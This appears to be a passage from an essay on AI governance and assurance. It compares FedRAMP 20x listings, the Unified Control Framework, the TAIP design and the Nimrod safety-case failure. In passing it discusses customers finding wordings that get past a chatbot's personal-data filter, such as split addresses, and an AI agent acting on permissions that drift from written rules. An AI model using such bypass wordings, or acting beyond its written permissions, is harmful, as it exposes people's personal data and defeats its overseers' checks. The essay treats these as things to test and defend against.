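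Since July, FedRAMP's public listings have shown each product's certification history and whether the provider is under orders to fix a problem (FedRAMP, 2026). Since October, they have also marked which 20x certifications come from the pilots. A buyer can therefore see when a service loses its good standing, which a vendor would be unlikely to show in its own table.

FedRAMP 20x evaluates the security of cloud services, so Perplexity's certificate doesn't show whether its answers are true. But the shop could use the same approach for its filter. Every hour, software could send a fictional customer's phone number through the filter, check whether the filter blocks it, and publish the result with the version number. The shop would then learn within an hour if somebody had switched the filter off, but it would still need fresh tests to catch new wordings that customers had found to get past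 it.

### Two designs for AI governance

Designs for AI have so far concentrated on connecting rules, controls and evidence. *The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) links 42 controls to 50 risk scenarios and to legal requirements. The paper is by three employees of Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. A company selects the risks and laws that apply to it and gets a list of the linked controls. Each control has instructions that list the people responsible and the evidence to keep, so the framework is more useful to staff than a bare table.

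However, the evidence mostly shows that a control exists. For restricting access to an AI system, the framework calls for written policies, configuration files, login set-up records, logs and review documents. A stronger check would be to try logging in with the account of someone who left the company last week.

In their framework, Eisenberg and colleagues assume that each control reduces its linked risks by a "non-negligible" amount, and they acknowledge that they don't measure how much. One control, an adversarial testing program, is linked to eight risk scenarios. A company could start such a program, test for only one of the eight, and appear to have addressed them all.

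Eisenberg et al. checked the framework mainly by interviewing colleagues and by mapping it to Colorado's AI Act. They found controls for 13 of the Act's 14 requirements and added one on incident response for the last. Adding that control completed the mapping but didn't make any AI system safer. They call for independent evaluation of whether companies that use the framework meet their obligations. They also suggest linking its risks to incident databases, which would be a good way to find out which of the 50 scenarios matter most.

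A company's controls can also change after somebody maps them. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that written rules about who may do what drift away from the permissions in the software because different teams maintain them on different schedules. This is a serious problem for an AI agent, because it acts on the permissions it has and no employee is there to notice that they conflict with the written rules.

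*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) addresses this kind of drift by making the status of a claim depend on live checks. It links a regulation to a claim, then to a risk, a control and the control's evidence. Each check passes or fails, and software combines the results into a status for the claim, the system and the whole organization. If a check at the bottom of the chain fails, the claim above it can lose its support without anyone editing a table, which is an advance over the Unified Control Framework.

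Reducing every result to success or failure has drawbacks, though. With a threshold of 2%, a filter that misses 0.2% of leaks gets the same result as one that misses 1.9%. False failures also add up. If a claim depends on 20 independent checks, each of which wrongly fails in 1% of runs, and any one failure invalidates the claim, then the claim would wrongly fail in about 18% of runs (1 − 0.99²⁰). Staff would soon be tempted to loosen the checks, as the maintainers of Sigma's detection rules did by adding exclusions.

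Lupo and colleagues built a benchmark, used it to compare 13 existing frameworks, and then rated their own design "posture-ready" on it. A design made to fill the gaps a benchmark revealed should do well on that benchmark. They also mapped the Australian government's AI guardrails to a deployment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which suggests that a company could set the system up. A harder test would be to secretly switch off a few controls in a working deployment and see how many the system reports, and how soon.

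### Objections

**Assurance cases can become paperwork.** On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared an assurance case for the Nimrod, called a safety case in aviation, for Britain's Ministry of Defence. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

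BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. The safety case described fuel leaks as improbable in the part of the aircraft where the fire probably started, although the fleet had a long history of leaks. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without having read BAE Systems' reports.

Haddon-Cave still thought that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident. The review therefore recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and simpler, and having people who know the aircraft write them. This answers part of the objection, because a comparison with maintenance records would have exposed the claim about fuel leaks, just as a review of incidents can expose a bad row in a mapping. But no format can make people search for a danger they don't believe in. A company can reduce this problem, though not remove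 it, by assigning another team to defeat each claim and rewarding it for succeeding.

**Testing can take up a large share of a small firm's staff.** Teuscher's submissions to the first FedRAMP 20x pilot needed one or two full-time engineers, who had AI tools and material from earlier audits. Teuscher, who once worked for a compliance-software vendor, presents this as minimal staffing. In a company of five people, two engineers would be 40% of the workforce.

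Companies can share much of the cost. The vendor can pay once for a large test of how well the filter recognizes personal data. Each customer then only has to check that its own messages reach the filter, by sending a few fictional phone numbers through every route. A few are enough because a route that bypasses the filter will usually let all of them through. If a small firm can't afford to test something, it can write "untested" in that row. The objection is therefore a good reason not to require a full test for every row, but it doesn't justify an unexplained tick.

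**Publishing failures can help attackers.** This is clearly true of the exact wording that gets past a filter. Even the shop's entry about split addresses is a useful hint, so the shop might share it only with business partners until it has fixed the problem. The objection is much weaker for error rates. Attackers can test a public chatbot as often as they like, while a buyer may have only the vendor's table, so hiding the miss rate mostly keeps the buyer uninformed.

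FedRAMP had to make this choice in July, when it published the names of the ten services that hadn't answered its security emails. The list may have shown attackers whose security inbox was unattended. FedRAMP published it only after trying the providers' security and sales contacts and asking their government customers for help. It didn't name providers that had answered late, as long as they submitted a plan to improve.
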